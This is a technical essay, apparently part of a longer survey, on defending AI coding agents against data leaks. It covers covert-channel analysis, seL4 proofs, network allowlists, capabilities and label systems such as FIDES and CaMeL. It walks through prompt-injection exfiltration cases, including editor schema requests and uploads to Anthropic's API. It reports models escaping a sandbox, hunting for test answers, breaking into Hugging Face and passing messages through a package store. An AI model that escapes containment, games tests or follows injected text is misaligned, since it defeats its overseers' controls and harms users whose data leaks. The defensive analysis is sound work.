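| Restrictions, each added to those above | What can still change the web server's log | What can still change the name server's log |
|---|---|---|
| None | Browsing, images, schemas | Lookups from the container |
| Browsing off | Images, schemas | Lookups from the container |
| Outside images off | Schemas | Lookups from the container |
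| Schema downloads off | Nothing listed | Lookups from the container |
| Outside lookups blocked | Nothing listed | Nothing listed |

"Nothing listed" is the strongest result this method can give, so the last row does not prove that the assistant cannot leak.

### From channels to sequences of steps

A matrix can show that the outsider may learn the private text, but it does not list the steps. *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991) introduced a way to search for them using a tree. The top of the tree is the goal of sending information through a particular attribute. To achieve this, some operation must modify the attribute and the receiver must recognise the change. The receiver may see the change directly or infer it from a second attribute. For an inferred change, the tree branches again to cover the ways the receiver could recognise a change in the second attribute. Each branch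 ends in an operation or in failure.

In an example from UC Davis, one process signals another by locking or unlocking a file. The receiver can check directly whether the file is locked. It can also try to open the file and then check whether it is open, since the attempt fails if the file is locked. Blocking the direct check would still leave the indirect one.

In one branch of the coding assistant's tree, the agent would write a JSON file, the editor would open it, and the outsider would read the web server's log. An engineer can run this sequence on the real product with harmless data and see whether a request arrives, which makes it more useful than a pair of marks in a table. The test can also expose a faulty safeguard, like OpenAI's popup script, that would otherwise lead the engineer to wrongly mark the branch as blocked.

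### What a matrix can miss

The matrix covers only the attributes and operations that someone has listed. UC Davis calls the method "comprehensive but incomplete" because it does not specify how to identify the shared resources.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a US government guide for makers and evaluators of secure operating systems, compares two analyses of Xenix, a version of Unix. The first was a matrix for three internal variables, built from the reference manuals. The second was an automated analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix. The manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for the operations that the manuals did connect with the variables, more than half of the marks in the matrix came only from the source code.

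This is a single comparison on an old system, and a different manual might have been more or less complete. But anyone who audits a commercial agent from its help pages relies on the same kind of evidence, and there is little reason to expect help pages for chat products to be more complete than manuals for a secure operating system. The worked example has a schema column only because the IDEsaster research had already made the behaviour public. An auditor who started from the agent's settings panel would probably have left it out.

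Gligor recommends analysing the source code as well as the descriptions. Applying one such method to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years, though perhaps much more of the work could be automated today. The maker of an agent can analyse its own code this way, but customers usually cannot. The maker also cannot always analyse the editor and extensions around the agent.

The opposite error is to list channels that nobody can use. Gligor reports that when analysts ran a flow-analysis tool on SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, they could not prove 68 of the resulting formulas safe. Only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. Working through a realistic sequence of steps removes many such false alarms.

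A matrix also goes out of date. Kemmerer tells analysts to record every change in what an operation reads or modifies, then check the new marks for channels. ChatGPT's HTML preview would have added a column in February 2026. A user who installs an extension or connects an MCP server may add several more columns without a new release from the agent's maker.

Kemmerer's method assumes a single shared processor on which only one process is active at a time, which fits agents badly. A coding assistant runs partly on the user's computer and partly on the vendor's servers, with many things happening at once. Marking what each operation reads and modifies still makes sense, but the matrix is a weaker guide to timing. The worked example has no row for a request's arrival time, even though a server's log normally records it.

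### Inventories of AI agents

Recent research on agents provides parts of such a matrix. Takashita's inventory of 143 tools, sorted by effect, is essentially a set of columns for the agent's own operations. It omits the chat window and the editor, so it could not have revealed an image or schema request. ChainFuzzer's links between tools resemble Kemmerer's indirect reads, but ChainFuzzer also covers only tools.

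In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue that these vulnerabilities are best understood as failures of information flow, provenance, privilege and state. They sort them into eight stages, from collecting training data to maintaining a deployed system. Their checklist for the tool-use stage includes excessive privileges, untrusted tool outputs and tools that misuse one another's authority. They also note that real attacks often combine several techniques, which is a reason to trace chains instead of checking items one at a time.

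The survey could help an auditor think of rows to add, but it classifies known weaknesses across many systems and does not list the channels of any one product. Its definition of a language model system includes memory stores, plug-ins, monitoring and human operators. The definition does not mention the program that displays or opens what the model writes, although that program sent the image and schema requests.

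### Proving that no information flows

Another approach is to define what it means for no information to flow, then prove that a system meets the definition. The usual definition is noninterference, which Gligor credits to Goguen and Meseguer. Let *X* and *Y* be two users of a system, and let *w* be any sequence of inputs that ends with one from *Y*. Write *Y*(*w*) for the output that *Y* then receives, and *w*/*X* for the same sequence with all of *X*'s inputs removed. *X* does not interfere with *Y* if, for every such sequence,

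*Y*(*w*) = *Y*(*w*/*X*)

The equation means that *Y* always sees what it would have seen if *X* had done nothing. If *X* is the coding assistant and *Y* is an outsider reading a server's log, a single image request makes the equation false. Nobody has to think of images beforehand, because the proof would fail at the operation that loads them. But the proof requires an exact description of the whole system, including the chat window.

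*seL4*, published by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues in 2013, presents one of the strongest results of this kind. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory, scheduling and communication between programs. An administrator can use it to divide a computer into partitions and specify which of them may send information to which others. The team proved, with a computer checking every step, that the kernel enforces a version of noninterference between the partitions. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, not only a simplified model. It assumes that once the system has started, all the programs running on the kernel are malicious and cooperate to get information out.

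The proof revealed channels that the team called "initially surprising even to those who had worked with seL4 for years". One came from how the kernel deletes objects, such as regions of memory. Programs use these objects through tokens called capabilities, and the kernel deletes an object when a program deletes the last capability for it. A program could therefore delete its own capability to find out whether another partition still had one. The team closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of every capability shared between partitions, kept where no program can delete it. If people who had worked on such a small kernel for years could overlook this channel, a vendor's confidence that it knows all the side effects of a code editor should carry little weight.

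The result holds only if the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code work correctly, and the administrator has configured the partitions properly. Devices must also not access memory directly, and the timer must be the only interrupt allowed. The work on information flow took about 51 person-months and built on an earlier proof that the kernel behaves as specified, which had taken about 25 person-years.

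The proof does not cover timing channels. Partitions can share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. One program's activity can push another's data out of the cache, which the second program can detect because its reads become slower. A program could also overrun its time slot by making a request to the kernel just before the slot ends. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave them to other methods.

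This gap is still open thirteen years later. *Time Protection*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, describes timing channels as the last fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems and says that current hardware does not allow complete protection. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* explains that the group's planned proof relies entirely on a new hardware-software contract that sets out what the hardware must guarantee.

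The proof has also been hard to add to the existing ones. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reports that the team originally planned for the kernel's abstract model to record every memory address it touched. That record changed in more than 125 places where many earlier proofs relied on nothing changing. The team made some repairs, but more than 685 breakages remained, and the work is still in progress.

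Even a complete timing proof would not have prevented the leaks in coding assistants, because the proof takes the administrator's policy as given. Suppose an administrator ran the agent, the editor and the network software in separate seL4 partitions. If the policy let the agent send files to the editor and let the editor use the network, it would also allow a schema request carrying private text. To stop the request, the administrator would have to cut the editor off from the network or route its traffic through a component that checks the destination.

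## Blocking by default at one boundary

A component that checks where traffic is going needs only a short list of permitted destinations, not a complete list of channels, because it refuses everything else. If a forgotten editor feature contacts a server that isn't on the list, the request fails.

Anyone who lists what to forbid has to think of each channel in advance, which gets harder as models improve. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that "nobody thought to write down". Anthropic's Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

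### Principles from 1975

The preference for specifying what is allowed rather than what is forbidden predates the web. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting data on shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They pointed out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative goal. It is hard to prove that such a goal has been met, because the designer must show that no threat has been overlooked. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the principles aim to make flaws rarer and less serious.

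The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves an entry off a list of permitted things, something useful stops working and a user soon complains. An omission from a list of forbidden things leaves access open, and normal use may never reveal it. Roo Code's list of protected settings files failed in this way when it left out workspace files.

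Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder include accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and are sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Several agent products do not meet this standard. In the Reprompt attack, Copilot checked only the first request for leaks, and Claude Code normally runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox cannot start.

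Under least privilege, each program and user has only the access their job requires. This limits the damage from an error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

In security engineering, a "reference monitor" is a component that checks every access, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough for people to analyse. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a small design because ordinary users do not try improper ways in, so someone has to look for them by inspecting the mechanism line by line.

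OpenAI's popup script in ChatGPT failed the first requirement because code in the preview could open a window without going through the script. Claude Code's documentation illustrates the tampering problem. A user can turn off the sandbox's file restrictions while keeping its network restrictions. Anthropic warns that a command could then rewrite start-up files or Claude Code's own settings and so widen its access the next time it runs. Claude Code therefore ignores this option in a project's settings, which a stranger may have written.

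### Two meanings of "capability"

In a product announcement, a capability is something the software can do, such as browsing the web, but in security research it is a reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object named on it. seL4 uses capabilities in this sense. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog that explains the idea to programmers, advises them not to be misled by the word.

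Disabling an agent's file reader removes a product feature, but the agent may still be able to read files because its shell usually still has the user's authority to open any file the user can open.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, who designed operating systems, became convinced that such tickets were necessary after an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. According to his paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

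Hardy considers whether the compiler should have checked the file name. Rejecting every file in another directory would block useful requests. Rejecting files in the compiler's own directory would block people who had a right to write there. Rejecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the check whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler more permission.

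The compiler is a confused deputy because it acts with authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and cannot specify which one applies to a request. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but some applications needed more. The conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would supply a ticket for the output file. A user who had no right to change the billing file would have no ticket for that file to give the compiler, so the compiler would not have to check names. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a university lecture, describes a modern equivalent in which the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler.

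The schema attack on code editors fits Hardy's description well, since the agent used the editor's network access and needed none of its own. If the file had to contain a ticket for the schema instead of an address, an agent without network access would have had no ticket to put there.

Capabilities help less with confusion inside the agent. A capability determines what its holder may do, but the model still receives the user's instructions and a stranger's in one sequence of tokens. An agent with one capability for private mail and another for an outside address can be misled into sending the mail to that address. The practical benefit is that software can issue only the capabilities a task needs, and Natanzi and Tang include this sort of scoping among the defences for agents that use tools.

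Most agents also run on operating systems that were not built this way. Hardy reports that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes did more harm than good, because the resulting systems had the disadvantages of both. But Hardy's own capability-based systems were usually smaller than comparable conventional ones, because the tickets replaced many special-purpose mechanisms.

### Where the boundary can sit

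A rule that blocks by default can apply at several points between the model and the outside world. The table compares five of these points against five disclosed leaks, assuming the rule works as intended.

| Where the rule applies | Image in a chat reply | Schema request by an editor | Ignored file read through the terminal | Name lookup from a code container | Label in a shared package store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
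| Model | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable |
| One tool | open | open | open | open | open |
| Host application | closed | closed | partly closed | open | open |
| Operating-system sandbox around commands | open | open | closed | closed if it covers lookups | open |
| Network allowlist for all traffic | closed unless a permitted host relays data | closed unless a permitted host relays data | open, but the data is harder to send | closed if it covers lookups | open |

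The model is a poor place for the rule because injected text can change what the model does. A rule on one tool would not have prevented any of these leaks, since none had to go through the tool that a user would have restricted. Where tool rules apply, they have an advantage over a firewall. Claude's web-fetching tool can take into account where an address came from, whereas a firewall can normally check only the destination server.

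The network allowlist blocks the most leaks, including the schema request, but it has to filter traffic from the machine that sends the request. EchoLeak's image request came from the employee's computer, so a filter around Microsoft's servers would have missed it. A network filter also can't stop an agent from deleting files, so a defender would want an operating-system sandbox as well.

Claude Code's sandbox combines the two for shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, commands can change files only in the working folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox that checks the domain. Anthropic also writes that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". This is too strong, because language servers (helper programs that analyse code for an editor or agent), file tools and MCP servers run outside the sandbox and are not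 confined to the proxy.

None of the placements reliably stops the leak in the last column, because the containers needed access to the package store to do their work. Closing that leak requires restricting what containers can do through the store.

### Codex's network settings

When OpenAI's Codex works in the cloud, it blocks all internet access for the agent by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Setup scripts run first, with full internet access, to install the software that a project needs. These scripts can use passwords and keys that the user has configured for the environment, but Codex removes them before the agent starts, so an injected instruction cannot leak them from there.

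A user can turn access on for one environment and choose an allowlist. The list can start empty, include a preset called "Common dependencies", or permit every domain. The preset contains about 70 domains for downloading code and packages. It includes GitHub and other sites where anyone can open an account, Google's and Microsoft's main domains, and two sites that host JSON schemas. A user who chooses the preset but needs only Python packages would permit far more domains than the task requires.

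The user can also restrict which HTTP methods, or types of request, Codex can use. Codex can be limited to GET, which fetches a page, HEAD, which fetches information about a page, and OPTIONS, which checks what a server will accept. It then blocks methods such as POST and PUT, which send data, and DELETE. This stops ordinary uploads, but private text can still leave in the address of a GET request, as it did in the image leaks, so the choice of domains still matters.

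On a user's own computer, Codex runs commands in an operating-system sandbox, again with the network off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings that interact:

| Command network access | Filtering proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off or on | No network access |
| On | Off | Unrestricted access |
| On | On | Only what the user's rules permit |

The proxy is off by default, so a user who turns on network access without also enabling the proxy permits every destination. This is a weakness in an otherwise cautious design. Once enabled, the proxy blocks every outside destination the user hasn't allowed, and a rule denying a domain always overrides one allowing it. By default, the proxy also blocks addresses on the computer itself and its private network, where a command might otherwise find another service to forward data.

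The proxy looks up each host name and blocks those that resolve to private addresses. But a domain's owner can switch it to a private address after the check, and OpenAI describes its protection against this as only best-effort. It recommends adding controls at a lower layer for anyone who expects hostile name servers.

These rules cover commands and the programs that commands start. A schema request from the editor around Codex would probably fall outside them. Web search has a separate setting, which by default returns results from OpenAI's stored index instead of live pages. For connected apps, Codex can ask for approval when a tool is marked as having side effects, so the check depends partly on how the tool's maker described it. This falls short of what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked for authority.

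### Permitted destinations that relay data

The main objection to allowlists is that a permitted destination can pass data on to someone else. The relays in EchoLeak and SearchLeak did this for images, and Johann Rehberger found a simpler case in October 2025. Claude's code interpreter could make network requests by then, and its default setting, "Package managers only", permitted a short list of domains. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the list also included Anthropic's own API, which other software uses to access Claude.

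That service can store files for any customer. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document containing hidden instructions, and Claude followed them and stored text from the user's previous conversation in Rehberger's account. The service accepted files of up to 30 megabytes. Every request went to a permitted domain, so the filter worked as Anthropic had built it. Claude often refused the injected instructions, but Rehberger found a version that it followed.

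Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, classing it as a model safety issue outside the scope of its bounty programme. On 30 October it reversed the decision, saying that such leaks were in scope and blaming a mistake in its process. Anthropic had already warned about data theft in its documentation and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. That advice was unrealistic for this leak, because the data went through a domain Anthropic had approved, under a setting whose name suggested that only package downloads were possible.

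The weakness was still present in another product in January 2026, when PromptArmor used the same service to take files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*).

Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic later did something close to this in Cowork. InfoQ (2026) reports that a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now accepts only the access token that Anthropic issued for that session. The change resembles Hardy's solution because the token both identifies the account and grants access to it, while a domain name identifies only the destination.

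InfoQ concludes that permitting a domain grants access to every function reachable through it. Few companies can fix this as Anthropic did, because they do not run the services they permit. In 2025, Anthropic warned Claude Code users that permitting a broad domain such as GitHub might let data out, and that its filter does not inspect the traffic. Docker, whose sandboxes for coding agents use a similar filter, tells customers to permit only domains they trust with their data.

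Inspecting the traffic would help in some cases. Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the host name a program supplies, and Anthropic acknowledges that a program may be able to disguise its real destination. For stronger protection, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and examines the traffic. That proxy would still need a rule for distinguishing a legitimate upload to GitHub from a leak.

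Another option is to reduce what can be stolen. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is an attacker, a user or a model that found a creative route. Passwords can be kept out this way, but the agent usually needs the private documents it is working on.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models escaped a test environment through its one permitted destination, with no outside attacker involved. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards reduced for the test (OpenAI, 2026). The environment allowed network access only for installing packages through an internal store. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store's software, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts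 AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the matter to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

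OpenAI's rule was about as restrictive as a useful allowlist can be, but its one exception, the package store, was a poor reference monitor. The store ran on Artifactory, the same product that later turned out to link separate ChatGPT accounts. Artifactory is a large program built to manage packages rather than to withstand attack, and it had its own internet connection for fetching them. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that any mechanism shared between users is a possible path for information, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the store to exchange messages.

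OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company has built further barriers so that one compromised service does not by itself give access to the internet. This sensibly corrects the reliance on a single boundary. The incident does not show that forbidding named features would have worked better, since the models used a flaw that nobody could have put on a list.

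### The cost in lost function

OpenAI admitted in July that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it reported significant delays to its most advanced research. Strict controls also slow ordinary users, on a smaller scale. A package may download from one domain, check its version on another and fetch a component from a third, and the installation fails until the user allows all three.

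OpenAI says it offers a preset list of domains for Codex because finding the right ones may take "some trial and error". OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, a newer Chinese edition of the page, suggests starting with a preset that works and then narrowing it. Few people are likely to narrow it, because a list that is too broad causes no visible trouble. Starting from an empty list takes longer, but someone will notice a missing domain when a request is blocked.

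Docker's *Policies* describes preset settings that differ in strictness. "Balanced" permits AI services, package managers, code hosts and container registries by default, while "Locked Down" requires the user to permit everything explicitly. Docker's software also logs the requests it blocks, so an administrator doesn't have to guess which domains to allow.

Claude Code asks the user when a command needs a new domain. Users don't have to list the allowed domains in advance, but the repeated prompts bring back the fatigue that makes approvals unreliable. In Auto mode, a classifier model reviews the domains instead, so the decision again depends on a model's judgement. Users can exempt programs that do not work inside the sandbox, but Anthropic warns that a broad exemption may let Claude write a file and then run it outside the sandbox.

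How much an allowlist limits an agent depends mainly on the agent's job. An agent that fixes bugs in one project can often work without network access once setup has installed the packages. An agent that researches unfamiliar companies needs pages that nobody can list beforehand, so blocking by default would remove most of its value. Stored copies of pages, which Codex uses by default and Lockdown Mode requires, restore only part of that value.

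## Tracking data with security labels

A network allowlist filters traffic by destination, so it cannot distinguish a useful upload to GitHub from a leak. Information-flow control adds a check on the data itself. Software labels each piece of data, derives a label for anything the agent makes from it, and checks the label before the data reaches a sink.

### Labels and how they combine

In 1976, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the usual way of arranging such labels. Every piece of data has a label, or security class, and the labels are ordered to show where information may go. In the notation of later papers, *a* ⊑ *b* means that data labelled *a* may flow to a place labelled *b*. The simplest order has two labels, with public ⊑ private. A program may then copy public text into a private folder, but not private text onto a public page.

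A program that combines two pieces of data has to label the result. The join of two labels, written *a* ⊔ *b*, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Joining public and private gives private. Labels ordered by restrictiveness form a lattice if any two of them have both a join and a meet, which is the most restrictive label that is no more restrictive than either.

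*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes finer labels that list who may read a document. A summary of two documents gets the join of their labels, which is the set of people on both lists. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read the other, then only B and C may read the summary.

Bell and LaPadula's 1973 confidentiality rules forbid "writing down", so a program holding secret data may not write to a less secret place. In 1977 Biba applied the same approach to integrity, or how far data can be trusted. Low-integrity data must not influence an action that needs high-integrity input. Integrity labels are ordered trusted ⊑ untrusted, so anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

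Systems that track data for agents usually give each piece of data a confidentiality label, because exfiltration is a failure of confidentiality, and an integrity label, because prompt injection is a failure of integrity.

### What labels can guarantee

In the form of noninterference used for seL4, one user's actions make no difference to what another user sees. For labelled data, the definition compares two runs of the same program. Let *s* and *t* be two starting states, and write *s* ≈ *t* if they contain the same public data. Let *P*(*s*) be the state that the program leaves behind when it starts from *s*. The program satisfies noninterference if, for all *s* and *t*,

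*s* ≈ *t* implies *P*(*s*) ≈ *P*(*t*)

Noninterference means that runs that differ only in their secret inputs give the same public outputs. Goguen and Meseguer published the idea in 1982. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, credits it with giving a formal basis to military systems that handle several levels of secrecy.

Noninterference rules out explicit flows, in which a program copies secret data to a public place. It also rules out implicit flows, in which a secret affects what the program does. Suppose an agent sends the word "done" to an outsider only if a private file mentions a merger. The message contains nothing from the file, but an outsider who knows the rule learns from it that the file mentions a merger.

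Costa and colleagues consider this too strict for agents, because it would more or less forbid an agent to write anything public after using any tool that might have read something private. They settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which requires that the particular sequence of operations an agent carried out would have had the same effect on public data whatever the secrets were. It does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of that sequence over another.

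Web browsers and some phone software make the same compromise, and it is probably the right one for most agents. An attacker who can only watch which tools an agent uses usually learns much less than one who receives a file.

### A refused message and a permitted file

The imaginary coding assistant shows how the check works. A user asks it for help with a project. The assistant reads a stranger's web page, which contains an injection, and then a private file. The agent's context is everything the model has read so far, and the software labels that context with the join of the labels on everything in it.

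| Step | Integrity | Confidentiality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | trusted | public | Context is trusted and public |
| Stranger's web page | untrusted | public | Context becomes untrusted and public |
| Private file | trusted | private | Context becomes untrusted and private |
| Message to an outsider | sink requires trusted | sink requires public | Refused |
| JSON file in the project | sink accepts untrusted | sink accepts private | Allowed |

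The message fails on both counts. The model does not perform the check, so the result does not depend on anyone recognising the injection or on how persuasive it was. If the agent had read the private file first, a careful policy would also have blocked it from fetching the web page, since a web address can carry private text.

The policy allows the agent to write the JSON file because it classes writing to the project folder as a local write, but this can still leak private data. If the file names a schema at a web address, the editor requests that address, and any private text in the address leaves the machine. All the labels in the table were correct and the check followed the policy exactly. The error was in the policy, which didn't account for the request that writing the file could cause. Classing the write as local seems reasonable because the folder already holds private files and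 programmers often want an agent to apply something it has read online.

In their formal model, Costa and colleagues give each tool a list of the variables it may write to, and their guarantee covers only the public variables on those lists. To describe the schema request, the file-writing tool's list would have to include the logs of outside web servers. The mistake is to list only the file, in which case the proof still holds but does not cover the leak. A label system therefore needs a correct list of sinks, which is as hard to produce as a complete list of channels.

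Treating every JSON write as an outgoing message would correct the policy but block much ordinary work. Turning off schema downloads prevents writes from sending data out through them. An egress allowlist around the editor is a useful second barrier because it doesn't depend on how the policy classifies the write.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps a label for the conversation and one for each value that a tool returns. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy for that tool. A tool with serious consequences may run only if no untrusted data influenced the call. A tool that sends data may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

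With these rules alone, one email from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most of what the user might ask for next. FIDES avoids this by hiding any tool result that would raise the conversation's label. It stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. An agent asked to forward three emails to a colleague can pass that name to the messaging tool without reading the emails.

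A model has to read the emails to summarise them, so FIDES uses a second, quarantined model that has no tools and puts its answer in another variable. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. An injection can still spoil the summary, but it can't make the quarantined model send anything.

An agent's next step sometimes depends on what an email says, as when a user asks it to create a calendar entry if anyone has requested a meeting. The planning model can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and receive only the answer. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is a single yes or no, and a policy may allow that much outside influence.

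Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging app Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. An ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out 152 of the injected instructions. FIDES with its policies on carried out none, after the team excluded three cases that AgentDojo counted as successes but the team judged harmless or wrongly scored. With the policies off, FIDES carried out 21, because the model could open the variables. The checks at the sinks were therefore essential, and hiding data mainly kept the agent useful.

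The zero result is less impressive than it looks. AgentDojo comes without labels, so the team marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a fair way to test FIDES's checking mechanism, but a company labelling its own data would not know in advance where the attacks are.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, completed when there was no attack. The averages weight the four environments equally.

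| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44 |
| FIDES with policies | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 61 |

FIDES recovers a good part of the usefulness that an ordinary agent loses under the policies. But the overall fall in usefulness, from 84% to 61%, is larger than the modest loss Costa and colleagues describe. Their figure of 6.3 percentage points compares the two agents with the policies off.

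Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably narrow the gap. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised the FIDES average from 50% to 61%, mainly because o1 was better at using variables. Some failures would remain with any model, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

FIDES does not cover implicit flows, or signals in the timing and size of network traffic. It also lets an injection change an answer, for instance by making a travel summary recommend a particular place, as long as the change does not cause a forbidden action or leak.

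The list of sinks deserves the most scrutiny. By default, FIDES treats replies to the user as inconsequential and does not check them, but in a chat client that loads outside images, a reply is one of the main ways data can leave. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES can check replies too, but someone has to know that the check is needed.

The policies for AgentDojo do take web requests into account. The policy for outgoing email treats an untrusted link in the message as a confidentiality violation, even if the recipients may read everything else. The policy for creating files checks only whether the call itself is trusted and ignores the labels on the file's contents. AgentDojo does not simulate a code editor that might act on the new file, so the benchmark could not show whether this is safe.

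In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that developers label their own data sources, and that any unlabelled source counts as trusted and public. This is the reverse of a fail-safe default, so if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads strangers' bug reports, everything keeps working and nobody notices. Microsoft says it is considering a stricter default and has asked developers for feedback.

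### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, but that model writes its whole plan before any results come back. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A quarantined model without tools extracts facts from untrusted text when the program needs them.

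CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data and are not the tickets that Hardy meant by the word. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

The tags are necessary because a fixed plan does not stop every attack. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent plans to read the messages in a channel, use the quarantined model to find Bob's email address and send Bob a note. An injection in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, but it can cause the quarantined model to return a different address, so that the agent sends the note to the wrong person while still following its plan. The tag on the address shows that it came from the channel, so a policy can block the agent from using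 it.

But Bob's real address would have come from the same channel and carried the same tag, so the policy has to either refuse both or allow both. Much of the usefulness that label systems lose comes from cases like this, where the user wants the agent to act on something a stranger wrote.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for agents, proves a noninterference theorem for it and expresses CaMeL's design in it. Under the theorem, changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value labelled as trusted. In one worked example, an injected instruction cannot alter the subject or body of a message, while the recipient's address, taken from a stranger's email, keeps its untrusted label.

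The theorem applies to the formal language, but CaMeL itself runs Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), even the restricted version of Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, such as errors that change which step runs next. These features prevent strong guarantees about information flow, so the paper recommends using a language designed for security instead.

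CaMeL also checks tool calls one at a time. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects an infected computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects the problem only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation. A rule that every open incident must eventually be closed is even harder to enforce this way, because no single call violates it. CaMeLoT, an extension to CaMeL, checks the plan against such rules before any tool runs. If the plan fails, CaMeLoT sends the planning model the sequence of steps that broke the rule so that it can try again.

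CaMeL's policies can express conditions that a plain lattice cannot, such as requiring a particular argument to come from a particular source. But Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that the guarantee depends on every hand-written policy being correct and complete. A policy function that classifies a JSON file as a local write would let the schema request through in CaMeL too.

### SPA and data that waits

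Agents increasingly remember data between requests, so data an attacker plants during one request can cause harm in a later one. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep its details, which include an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. An ordinary-looking account number is enough to misdirect the payment, so the attacker doesn't need to hide an instruction in the invoice.

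SPA stores each result with its label. When the user makes a later request, the planning model receives only a description of each stored result, such as "invoice details", not the contents. If the new plan uses a stored value, the value keeps its label, so Tuesday's payment depends on data that SPA still labels as untrusted.

For each request, the planning model writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. This is the sort of purpose-built language that *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends. A checker then works through the plan before any tool runs. For a step that uses the values *x*₁ to *xₙ*, it computes

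label of the step = *c* ⊔ label(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*xₙ*)

Here *c* is the label of the decisions that led to the step. If the plan sends "done" only when a private file mentions a merger, *c* is private, so the message counts as private even though its text is fixed. SPA can therefore track implicit flows through a plan's branches and loops, which explicit secrecy does not cover. This works because the plan shows every branch in advance. A checker would have nothing to analyse if the model decided as it went along.

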